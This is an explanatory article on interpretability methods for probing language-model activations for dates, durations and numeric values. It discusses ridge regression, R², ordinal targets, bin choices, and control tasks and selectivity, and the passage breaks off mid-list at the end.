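# Controls and confounds in probing language models for dates and other continuous values

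## Reading a date from a model's activations

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal state, while the language model stays fixed. Many early probes predicted categories, such as a word's part of speech. When the property is a number, such as the year in which a person died, the probe outputs a number and is judged by how far it is from the correct value. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes probing with two functions. The language model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, producing an intermediate state *f_l(x)* at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that state to the property *z*. Belinkov notes that the probe's score depends on the choice of *g* and the labelled examples as well as on the language model, and this causes most of the problems with probing.

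### From a name to a vector

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Meta's Llama-2 models use a list of 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Common words have their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces that may not mean anything. For example, Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Names are usually split too. With the tokenizer of the Pythia models, 97% of the names of places and people that Barenholtz (2026) examined in *World Properties without World Models* took up more than one token, and the median was three.

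Take "Carl Sagan". The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which is the same wherever that token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*,

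$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the vector at token *i* after layer *l*, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation: a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, the model with 7 billion parameters, and of 8,192 in Llama-2-70B.

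A name of three tokens yields three activations per layer, and probing studies usually keep only the last, because attention in these models reaches only backwards. The vector at "Carl" cannot contain anything about "Sagan", since the text could still continue with Linnaeus or Jung. The last token of the surname is the first place where the whole name is available. Feucht and colleagues make the same point about the Space Needle (the text after "Space" might turn out to be "Space Jam"), and they cite earlier work that found facts about a subject concentrated at its last token. They also trained probes on Llama-2-7B to identify the current token and the ones before it. At the last token of a known entity, the accuracy of these probes fell sharply within the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. So by the middle of the network, the activation at the end of "Carl Sagan" is a poor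 record of the characters in the name. Other information has replaced them, but the experiment does not identify a date as part of it.

The part of the network that contributes most to recalling a fact seems to vary between models. Choe and colleagues found that it was the early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, and early attention in Qwen models.

### Fitting the probe and scoring it

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama-2 models in this way and saved the last-token activation at every layer. For *n* names this gives, at each layer, a table *A* with *n* rows and as many columns as the activation has numbers. Beside it goes a column *Y* with the *n* true dates. Their probe was ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

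$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

*W* holds one weight for each number in the activation, and the predicted date is the weighted sum. Geometrically, *W* is a direction in activation space, and the prediction measures how far along that direction a name's activation lies. The first term of the loss is the total squared error, and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to *W* to zero gives $(A^\top A + \lambda I)W = A^\top Y$, and solving for *W* gives the closed form on the right.

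With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares. The activation matrix has thousands of columns, many of them nearly redundant, so least squares can produce huge weights that cancel out on the training names but give bad predictions for new ones. Adding λ to the diagonal makes the matrix safely invertible and shrinks the weights towards zero, more in some directions than others. Along a principal direction in which the training activations have total squared size *s*², ridge regression keeps a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + λ) of the least-squares fit, so it keeps almost all of a pattern that varies strongly from name to name and very little of a faint one.

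Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the probe to all but one of the training names, predicts the date of the omitted name, and repeats this for every name. Refitting the probe each time would take tens of thousands of fits for each candidate λ, but ridge regression has a shortcut that needs only one fit for each λ. The leave-one-out error for name *i* is $e_i/(1 - H_{ii})$, where $e_i$ is the ordinary error from a single fit to all the names and $H_{ii}$ is a diagonal entry of $A(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top$. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) traces this shortcut to a 1979 result by Golub and colleagues.

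The usual score for such a probe is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean date. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the mean scores 0. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, recommend R² over raw error measures because it does not depend on the units or range of the target. For the same reason, R² alone does not show how many years off a probe's dates are. An R² of 0.835 leaves 16.5% of the variance unexplained, so the root-mean-square error is about 41% of the standard deviation of the dates. That could be a year or a couple of centuries, depending on how widely the dates are spread. When Barenholtz rebuilt the Llama-2-7B probe for years of death, its R²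 was 0.78 and its median error was 95 years, over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a good deal of noise, so its score on the names used for fitting would mean little. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore set aside part of each dataset as a test set (a little over 7,000 people for the historical figures) and computed R² only there. R² can drop below zero on the test set, because fitting doesn't guarantee that the probe will beat the mean on names outside its training set. If half of an author's novels were in the training set and half in the test set, a probe could date the ones in the test set from the author's name, so for songs, films and books Gurnee and Tegmark kept everything by one creator on the same side of the split.

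### The results of 2023

Three of their six datasets concerned time (the other three were places in the world, the United States and New York City).

- 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They kept the 350 most famous people from each decade, with a person's index number in the database Wikidata as an admittedly imperfect measure of fame. Three hundred decades at 350 apiece would make 105,000 people, so a great many decades must have fallen short.
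- 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, each with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years. Titles are often generic, so the input included the creator, as in "Stephen King's It".
- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, all from the first ten pages of the print edition and from desks that cover current events.

The scores below are R² on held-out items, using activations from 60% of the way up the model's layers. "Nonlinear" refers to a small neural network that Gurnee and Tegmark trained as a probe to compare with the linear one.

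| Model | Probe | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

Larger models gave better scores throughout. Within a model, accuracy rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In Barenholtz's rerun, the layers of Llama-2-7B raised R² for year of death from 0.31 at the very bottom, where the activation is just the embedding of the name's last token, to 0.78 at layer 24.

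Prompts that asked for the relevant date, such as a question about when a book came out, made little or no difference to the probe's scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, and so did writing the name in capitals. For headlines, scores improved when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop and used the activation at that token. They took this as a sign that the model summarizes the sentence at its closing punctuation.

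The nonlinear probe tested whether dates lie along a straight direction. It had the form $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ with 256 hidden units, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it could have fitted dates that lie along a curve in the activations. On the temporal datasets it never beat the linear probe by more than 0.014. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that models represent time linearly, "or at the very least" that dates are linearly decodable. The weaker claim is safer because the nonlinear probe likely overfitted on one of the datasets. On headlines in the 7B model it scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564, although a network of that form can approximate any linear function. It had about a million weights and fewer than 30,000 headlines to fit them on. A probe that overfits can miss a curve, so its low score is little evidence that the dates lie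 along a straight direction.

Researchers were debating whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the world. Gurnee and Tegmark reported evidence for the latter, including "basic ingredients of a world model". In addition to measuring R², they tested probes on centuries and decades absent from the probes' training data and looked for single neurons whose activity tracks time. They also cautioned that a good linear probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

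### Written dates and recalled dates

These experiments normally probe for recalled dates, which are missing from the input. "Carl Sagan" contains no year, so if 1996 can be recovered from the activation, it must come from what the model learned about Sagan in training. Other experiments probe for written dates, which appear in the input as digits or words. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used prompts such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the part of the activation at the last token of the year that determines whether the next verb is "was" or "will". *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear regression to recover the years 1990 to 2024 from activations for dates written in three formats and five languages.

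When the text contains a date, its tokens already spell out the answer. Models split dates into tokens differently. Llama-2 splits every number into single digits, so 1996 takes four tokens, while the OLMo2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied split "2002" into "200" and "2".

Headlines fall somewhere between the two. One of Gurnee and Tegmark's examples, "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", contains no year, but a reader who had never heard of that particular Hajj could still date it to 2020. Their filters, which were based on page, desk and question marks, also didn't remove headlines that include a year.

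### What a successful probe might be reading

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probe scores as a sign of a representation's "quality", or of the "readability" or "extractability" of its information, often without defining these terms. For dates, a high R² could have at least four explanations.

The activation may contain an encoded value, a graded quantity that tracks the year itself across wordings, people and periods. In that case, a single direction would place Cleopatra before Dante, Dante before Sagan, and someone who died in 1990 slightly before Sagan.

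The probe may instead be detecting membership in a coarse group, such as people from the same century. The activation might encode only that Sagan was a twentieth-century figure, and the probe would then output a typical year of death for the twentieth-century people in its training set.

Lexical correlates are features of words that are associated with a date but are not themselves dates. Even static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, contain some of them. For example, "Blanche of Castile" sounds like medieval royalty, and a probe could predict the thirteenth century from the form of the name and the words that tend to appear near such names.

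Finally, the probe may have memorised its labels. With 8,192 adjustable weights, it could link the distinctive features of the activation for "Cleopatra" to 30 BC, or to any other year assigned to her in the training data.

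## Numbers, ranks and bins as probe targets

A researcher training a probe for dates must first choose how to represent the dates. Dante's year of death can be the number 1321, a position in an ordered series of centuries, or the label "1300s", with no stated relation to "1200s" or "1400s". This choice determines which errors training penalizes most. The researcher must also choose how to score the trained probe, and the same probe can look good or bad depending on the score used.

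### Three kinds of target

Regression uses the number itself as the target. Ridge regression minimises squared error, so a 100-year error adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a 10-year error. It also assumes that ten years covers the same distance along the probe's direction in 900 BC as in 1990.

A researcher who expects a different spacing can regress on the logarithm of the number. The probe's errors are then ratios, so mistaking one week for two counts as much as mistaking fifty years for a hundred. Logarithms suit durations, which have a natural zero, better than calendar years. The logarithm of a calendar year depends on where the calendar starts, and a year BC, written as a negative number, has no logarithm.

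Ordinal logistic regression keeps the order and drops the spacing. In the classical version, which Twomey, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2019), in *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification*, describe, the probe computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ from the activation *x*, just as ridge regression does. Thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < … then cut the line into *K* levels. The probability that an item belongs to level *k* or a lower one is

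$$P(y \le k \mid x) = \sigma(\theta_k - w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

and subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of level *k* alone:

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \sigma(\theta_k - w^\top x) - \sigma(\theta_{k-1} - w^\top x)$$

with θ₀ = −∞ and θ_K = ∞. Training fits the weights and the thresholds together, so a level can be wide or narrow.

Suppose there are three centuries, with thresholds at 1 and 3. A person whose weighted sum is 6 gets probabilities of 0.007 for the earliest century, 0.041 for the middle one and 0.953 for the latest. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct century, so it is 3.2 if the person belongs to the middle century and 5.0 if they belong to the earliest. The loss is therefore larger for distant misses than for near ones, even though the probe is trained without the number of years between centuries.

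Ordinal probes make sense for labels whose spacing is unknown, such as ratings. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two language models score 1,600 news summaries that experts had already rated from 1 to 5. The step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, so they fitted ordinal probes to the models' activations. On 320 held-out summaries, the coherence probe on Gemma 3 had an agreement of 0.68 with the experts' median rating, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemma's reported scores had an agreement of 0.50, but Gemma, unlike the probe, was not trained on the experts' ratings.

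Multi-class classification assumes neither order nor spacing. Each bin has its own weights:

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top x + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top x + b_j)}$$

A linear classifier that sorts Llama-2-70B's 8,192-number activations into thirty centuries has about 246,000 weights, while the ordinal probe has 8,192 weights and 29 thresholds. Its loss also ignores the order of the centuries. If the classifier gives Dante's true century a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability is on the thirteenth century or the twentieth.

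Researchers sometimes train an unordered classifier and then score it by rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions reproduce the true order. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) does this for models that take images as well as text. The best rank correlation on HCI, a set of photographs labelled by decade, was 0.843. This shows that a linear probe can recover the decades, but it is weak evidence that the activations arrange them in order, because a classifier that recognised each decade by some unrelated feature would score 1 if it made no mistakes. The mistakes would be better evidence, because they should fall mostly on neighbouring decades if the activations are ordered.

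### The same activations with different targets

An early comparison, *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020), used two probes to predict the typical length, mass and price of objects from a model's representation of their names. One predicted the logarithm of the median value by regression, and the other chose among 12 logarithmically spaced buckets. With the 2018 language model BERT, the bucket probe chose the right bucket for length 42% of the time. The regression probe was right 24% of the time, no better than giving every object the same answer. But in comparisons of which of two things was bigger or heavier, the regression probe was right 71% of the time and the bucket probe 49%.

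Each probe was at a disadvantage on one of these tests. The bucket probe trained on the full distribution of values for each object, while the regression probe trained only on the median. In the pairwise test, the bucket probe could only treat two objects in the same bucket as equal.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a similar reversal when they predicted the proficiency of language learners from their essays. These are their results for three linear probes on one model, E5-Large:

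| Probe | Quadratic weighted kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.640 | 0.457 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.636 | 0.469 |
| Unordered classes | 0.581 | 0.483 |

Quadratically weighted kappa penalises an error by the square of its distance in levels, while F1 treats a near miss like any other error. The order of the probes reverses completely between the two columns. In both studies, the probes tended to do best on the score that most resembled their training loss, so reporting only one score can unintentionally favour one kind of target.

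### Four people and two predictors

The scores can be far apart. Suppose four people died in 1510, 1590, 1810 and 1890. Predictor A always gives the midpoint of the right century, while predictor B puts everyone close to 1700.

| True year | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1510 | 1550 | 1690 |
| 1590 | 1550 | 1695 |
| 1810 | 1850 | 1705 |
| 1890 | 1850 | 1710 |

The true years average 1700, and their squared distances from that average add up to 96,400. Predictor A is 40 years off every time, for a total squared error of 6,400, so its R² is 1 − 6,400/96,400, or 0.93. Predictor B's total squared error is 86,850, for an R² of 0.10.

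| Score | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Right century | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Pairs within a century in the right order | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the true years and the ranks of the predictions. Without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. For predictor B, every difference is zero, so the correlation is 1. Predictor A's tied predictions share the ranks 1.5 and 3.5, and its correlation is 0.89.

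Predictor A's R² supports the claim that its dates are close to the true ones, relative to the spread of the true dates. It does not support a claim about order within a century, where A has no information. A researcher couldn't detect this lack of information from the rank correlation of 0.89 either, and would have to compare people from the same century.

Predictor B's rank correlation supports a claim about order but not about years. Even the claim about order would need more people, since four random guesses are in the right order one time in 24. But B's errors are easy to correct. Multiplying each prediction's distance from 1700 by 19.6 changes the predictions to 1504, 1602, 1798 and 1896, which have an R² of 0.996, although 1602 and 1798 are each still in the wrong century by two years. No such formula can correct A's errors, because A gives the same output for 1510 and 1590.

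The symbol R² can hide this difference. *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning*, a chemistry paper, points out that some researchers use it for the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which ignores any constant offset. Predictor B's squared correlation is 0.996 before any repair, so its R² could be reported as 0.10 or 0.996, depending on the definition.

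Gurnee and Tegmark got a result similar to predictor B when they tested probes on a kind of artwork, such as books, that was missing from the probes' training data. The errors grew, but the rank correlation stayed high. They suspected that the probe ordered the works correctly but got the offset wrong, because songs, films and books are distributed differently across the decades.

### Where the bin edges fall

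Predictor B gets no century right. If the bins are instead two centuries wide and start at 1500, the same predictions are right for all four people, since 1690 and 1695 fall in the first bin and 1705 and 1710 in the second. B's accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, and accuracy no longer distinguishes A from B.

Bin edges can also create differences between nearly equal values. Century labels separate deaths in 1599 and 1600 but group deaths in 1500 and 1599. *Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour* reports that 30% of the papers it sampled from six journals had turned a continuous variable into categories, rarely with a reason for the cut-off. In its simulations, doing so reduced statistical power, and moving the cut-off could change the interpretation. For a date probe, a simple check is to shift all the edges by half a bin and score the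 probe again.

Bin edges may also coincide with something visible in the text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) labelled numbers in ordinary text by their power of ten, so that 100 and 999 have the same label and 1,000 has the next one. For a whole number, this label is the number of digits minus one, so a probe could predict it from the digit count. Ridge regression predicted the labels with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 in three models. But when Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each label, the averages did not line up in order of size along the main directions in which they differed. A probe can therefore find a direction that predicts a number's size fairly well even when the main differences between the averages don't follow that order.

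### R² and the range of dates

If we remove the two later people from the example, predictor A's R² falls from 0.93 to zero. A still predicts 1550 for the other two, but 1550 is now the mean of the true years, so A does no better than guessing the mean. A researcher can therefore raise R² by sampling a wider range of dates.

R² can depend heavily on the range of dates in a dataset. A probe with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 years would have an R² above 0.999 on dates spread evenly over 3,000 years, about 0.02 over 70 years, and about −47 over ten years. These are roughly the ranges of Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures, artworks and headlines, so their R² values can't be compared across datasets as measures of precision. The best headline probe had a lower R² than the best probe for historical figures (0.746 against 0.835), but its typical error must have been under three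 years because the headlines covered such a short range. Over a wide range, R² also depends far more on getting the century right than on getting the order within it right, and Barenholtz found that language models outperformed static word embeddings mostly in identifying the century.

A probe can have a nearly perfect R² and still fail to tell which of two close numbers is larger. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithms of numbers in prompts such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" For Mistral-7B the R² was above 0.998. They then used the predictions to decide which number in each pair was larger. In all the models they probed, this method began to fail when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other.

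Despite that failure, the comparison could still be decoded from the activations. Yuchi and colleagues trained another probe, at the end of the prompt, to classify which number was larger. It was generally more accurate on close pairs, and much more accurate for four of the seven models.

### Why rank correlation rises first

Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the top *k* principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, gradually increasing *k*. The rank correlation on held-out items rose much faster than R² as *k* increased. They concluded that the model represents time in its top components, and that the probe needs the other components to convert the model's own coordinates into calendar years.

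A probe with one component can only stretch and shift it. If that component places ancient people too close together and modern people too far apart, the probe will put people in the right order but give them the wrong dates. More components, each related to time somewhat differently, let the weighted sum correct the spacing. An error like predictor B's wouldn't explain the gap, because least squares already finds the best stretch and shift.

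Some of the gap between rank correlation and R² is arithmetic. If predictions have an ordinary correlation of 0.7 with the true dates, their R² can be at most 0.49, and Spearman's correlation is usually close to the ordinary one. Rank correlation will therefore look better than R² even when the spacing is perfect, and squaring it first would make the comparison fairer. Coarse information is also enough for a high rank correlation. A probe that sorted people into three equally large eras, with no order inside them, would have a rank correlation of about 0.94. The early rise in rank correlation fits Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation, but a few components that separate broad periods would produce it too.

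### Logarithmic time

A probe for plain years may miss a date that a model represents if the model spaces years differently from the calendar. To look for this spacing, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance: the difference between the logarithms of the two years, the number of characters that differ, and a logarithmic distance measured from 2025, which packs years more tightly the further they are from the present. The measure based on 2025 predicted the ratings best in most models. When the prompt called the same digits numbers instead of years, the difference between logarithms predicted the ratings best in most models.

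Li and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the three distances from activations. In the Qwen models, the difference between logarithms became readable in the early layers, and the distance based on 2025 peaked in later ones. The early result is weak evidence about compression, since the logarithm of a year is almost a straight line over this range (its correlation with the year itself is about 0.998). The distance based on 2025 is more distinctive, but they fixed 2025 in advance. When they estimated the reference year from the ratings, the estimates ranged from 2010 to 2024 for the five models with a fairly clear reference year.

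Durations allow a better test because they cover a much wider range of magnitudes. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) used about 500 sentences about waiting for something, such as a family expecting a child. Each sentence came in ten versions that differed only in the time given: tomorrow, or in a week, a month, half a year, one year, five years, ten years, fifty years, a hundred years or five hundred years. They ran the sentences through seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each time phrase, measured the position of each average along a single direction, and fitted a straight line to the ten positions against the logarithm of the number of days.

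Averaged over layers, the R² of the fit ranged from 0.905 in Pythia-12B to 0.954 in Qwen3-14B. Gupta and Shenk concluded that models encode durations logarithmically, much as human perception compresses the intensity of a stimulus.

They also fitted four other curves and compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a fit's error with a penalty of two points per parameter. A lower AIC is better, and they treated differences of up to 6 as inconclusive. The table gives each curve's AIC minus that of the logarithmic fit, so a positive number means the logarithmic fit scored better.

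| Rival curve | Parameters | Difference in AIC, across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in rank (1 to 10) | 2 | +2.6 to +4.8 |
| Power law | 3 | about +2.0 |
| S-shaped curve in the logarithm | 4 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| Two straight segments in the logarithm | 4 | −10.7 to −19.6 |

The comparison with rank matters most because it distinguishes a scale of durations from a sequence of phrases. Gupta and Shenk write that the result establishes a logarithmic magnitude over rank, but by their own rule the comparison is inconclusive for all seven models. The differences imply that a straight line in rank would have an R² of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. The two are hard to separate with their phrases because the durations grow by fairly even ratios, and the logarithm of the days correlates at 0.995 with the numbers 1 to 10. A set such as "tomorrow", "in two days", "in three days" and "in a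 century" would have separated them much better. The logarithm did fit better than rank in 97.4% of layers, but these are not independent tests, since each layer adds to the output of the one before.

The power law fitted as well as the logarithm and scored worse only because of the two-point penalty for its extra parameter. Its exponent had shrunk towards zero, where a power law approaches a logarithm.

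The two-segment and S-shaped curves fit decisively better than the logarithm in every model. Gupta and Shenk leave them out of the final test because they regard them as refinements of the logarithmic curve, which flattens at durations of several centuries. That may be right, but AIC already penalizes these curves for their extra parameters. A better reason for caution is that AIC penalizes complicated curves too little when there are only ten data points. The standard small-sample correction would shift both comparisons by 11 AIC points in the logarithm's favor. The two-segment curve would then fit decisively better than the logarithm in three of the seven models, and the S-shaped curve in none.

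Ten averages can show that the phrases lie roughly in order along a direction, with steps much closer to equal ratios than to equal numbers of days. But averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the scatter, so the result doesn't show how well the direction works for a single sentence. The R² describes a line's fit to the same ten points that determined it, so it isn't comparable to the R² of a date probe on held-out people. Gupta and Shenk resampled the sentences 500 times to estimate uncertainty, but this adds no new durations. Each duration also had only one phrase, so the wording never varied independently of the duration.

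The direction came from a probe that Gupta and Shenk had trained on other sentences to tell short-term from long-term ones. This is partly a strength, because the probe had no training on the spacing of the ten phrases, whereas a regression on the number of days would have fitted whatever combination of features gave the right spacing. But any direction that separates short from long will put "tomorrow" near one end and "in a century" near the other. If it placed the five shortest durations at one point and the five longest at another, the R² against the logarithm of days would be 0.73, above the 0.70 that Gupta and Shenk required. The scores they found are well above 0.73, so the phrases in the middle do seem to be graded. They might be graded by the number of days, or by how strongly each phrase resembles the short-term and long-term sentences in the probe's training data.

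## Control tasks and selectivity for numeric targets

A probe has thousands of weights, so it may memorize a label for each word instead of reading information the language model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They designed it for categories, and it needs some changes before it works for dates.

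### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes chose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word in the corpus a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of the word then carried that tag, so if "run" drew the tag for prepositions, it was labeled a preposition in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and scored it on held-out sentences.

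The control task's labels are arbitrary, so ELMo cannot have learned them. The probe can still learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
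| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it memorises so well that we can infer little about ELMo from the extra accuracy. It also often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, which the linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a proper noun.

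A probe can only apply a memorised tag to a word that appeared in its training data. The best possible accuracy on the control task is therefore the share of held-out words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. This ceiling is high for ordinary text, which repeats many words, but close to chance for a list of historical figures, where each name usually occurs once.

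### Random years for names

The obvious numeric version gives each person a random year, drawn from the real years of death, and trains a ridge probe on those. Selectivity becomes

$$S = R^2_{\text{real}} - R^2_{\text{control}}$$

or, in years, the control probe's typical error minus the real probe's (the order flips because a smaller error is better).

Suppose the draw gives Dante 1874 and Cleopatra 1320, and both are in the test set. Nothing in the training data bears on either year, so no probe can do better than guess the mean. For a prediction $\hat{y}$ that is independent of the true value $y$, the expected squared error is

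$$E[(y-\hat{y})^2] = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + (E[\hat{y}] - \mu)^2$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the years. If the predictions are right on average, the control R² is about −Var(ŷ)/σ². It is zero at best, and then selectivity is just the real score under another name. If the predictions vary, it is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the selectivity. So the probe gets a bonus for overfitting.

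### How much noise a probe can fit

The bonus can be large. Take ordinary least squares with an intercept and 4,096 features, the size of a Llama-2-7B activation, and fit it to 8,000 names with random years. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the exact distribution of R² on the training data when the target is normally distributed noise:

$$R^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\frac{p-1}{2}, \frac{n-p}{2}\right), \qquad E[R^2] = \frac{p-1}{n-1}$$

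Here *p* counts the intercept, so it is 4,097, and the mean R² is 4,096/7,999, or about 0.51. On average, then, the probe accounts for half the variance of years that have nothing to do with the names. The standard deviation is only 0.008, so practically every draw of random years gives nearly the same result.

Once the mean is removed, the 8,000 random years form a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction in a 7,999-dimensional space. The features span 4,096 of those dimensions. Least squares fits the part of the vector that lies in those 4,096 dimensions, which on average is 4,096/7,999 of its squared length. The 8,192 features of Llama-2-70B would fit the random years for 8,000 names perfectly.

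On new names the same probe does much worse than guessing the mean. If the features are normally distributed, its expected squared error is about 2.05 times the variance of the years, for an R² of about −1.05. If the real dates are a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the noise makes up 20% of their variance, least squares would get a held-out R² of about 0.59 on the real dates and a selectivity of 0.59 + 1.05 = 1.64. A well-tuned ridge probe would do better on the real dates. But if its penalty were tuned separately for the random years, its control score would be close to zero and its selectivity could not be much above 0.8, so selectivity would favour least squares.

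The choice of penalty therefore matters. *ExplainIt!* (2019) reports simulations with 1,000 data points and 500 features of pure noise, where least squares has an average training R² of about 0.5. Ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty brought the score back towards zero. Tuning the penalty on the control task will usually select a heavy one, so the probe predicts the mean. Reusing the penalty from the real task instead shows what the actual date probe could have memorised, which seems closer to the purpose of a control.

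Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on two Pythia models to predict numbers such as the log-probability of a token, or of a token given the one before. They split the data so that no token, pair or triple appeared in both the training and test sets, and drew random control values from the distribution of the real ones. The control R² was negative throughout, so selectivity, the real R² minus the control R², exceeded the maximum possible R² of 1 for some of these tasks. They explain the cause, and it did little harm to their study of when in training the scores rise, because the control scores hardly changed over training and subtracting them mostly shifted the curve upwards.

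The choice between raw R² and selectivity matters more when researchers compare layers. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used ridge probes to predict 58 numeric properties of words, such as how concrete people judge them to be. As a control, it randomly permuted the values, which gave R² scores from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity is the raw R² minus this permuted R². In encoder models (such as BERT, which reads text in both directions), the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in about 30% of cases by raw R² but in only 7% by selectivity. Because the two scores differ only by the permuted R², the change in ranking comes entirely from how badly the probes overfit at each layer.

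### Labels that recur across the split

A numeric control task works only if the random values are assigned to something that occurs in both the training and the test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how to do this with binary labels. They had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, then copied single activations from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label. Its average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.5 for chance.

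Activations from early in the reasoning recover more often, so a probe might simply estimate the position and predict the success rate there. Holding out whole questions doesn't prevent this, since almost every chain of reasoning has a tenth token and a fiftieth. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls around position:

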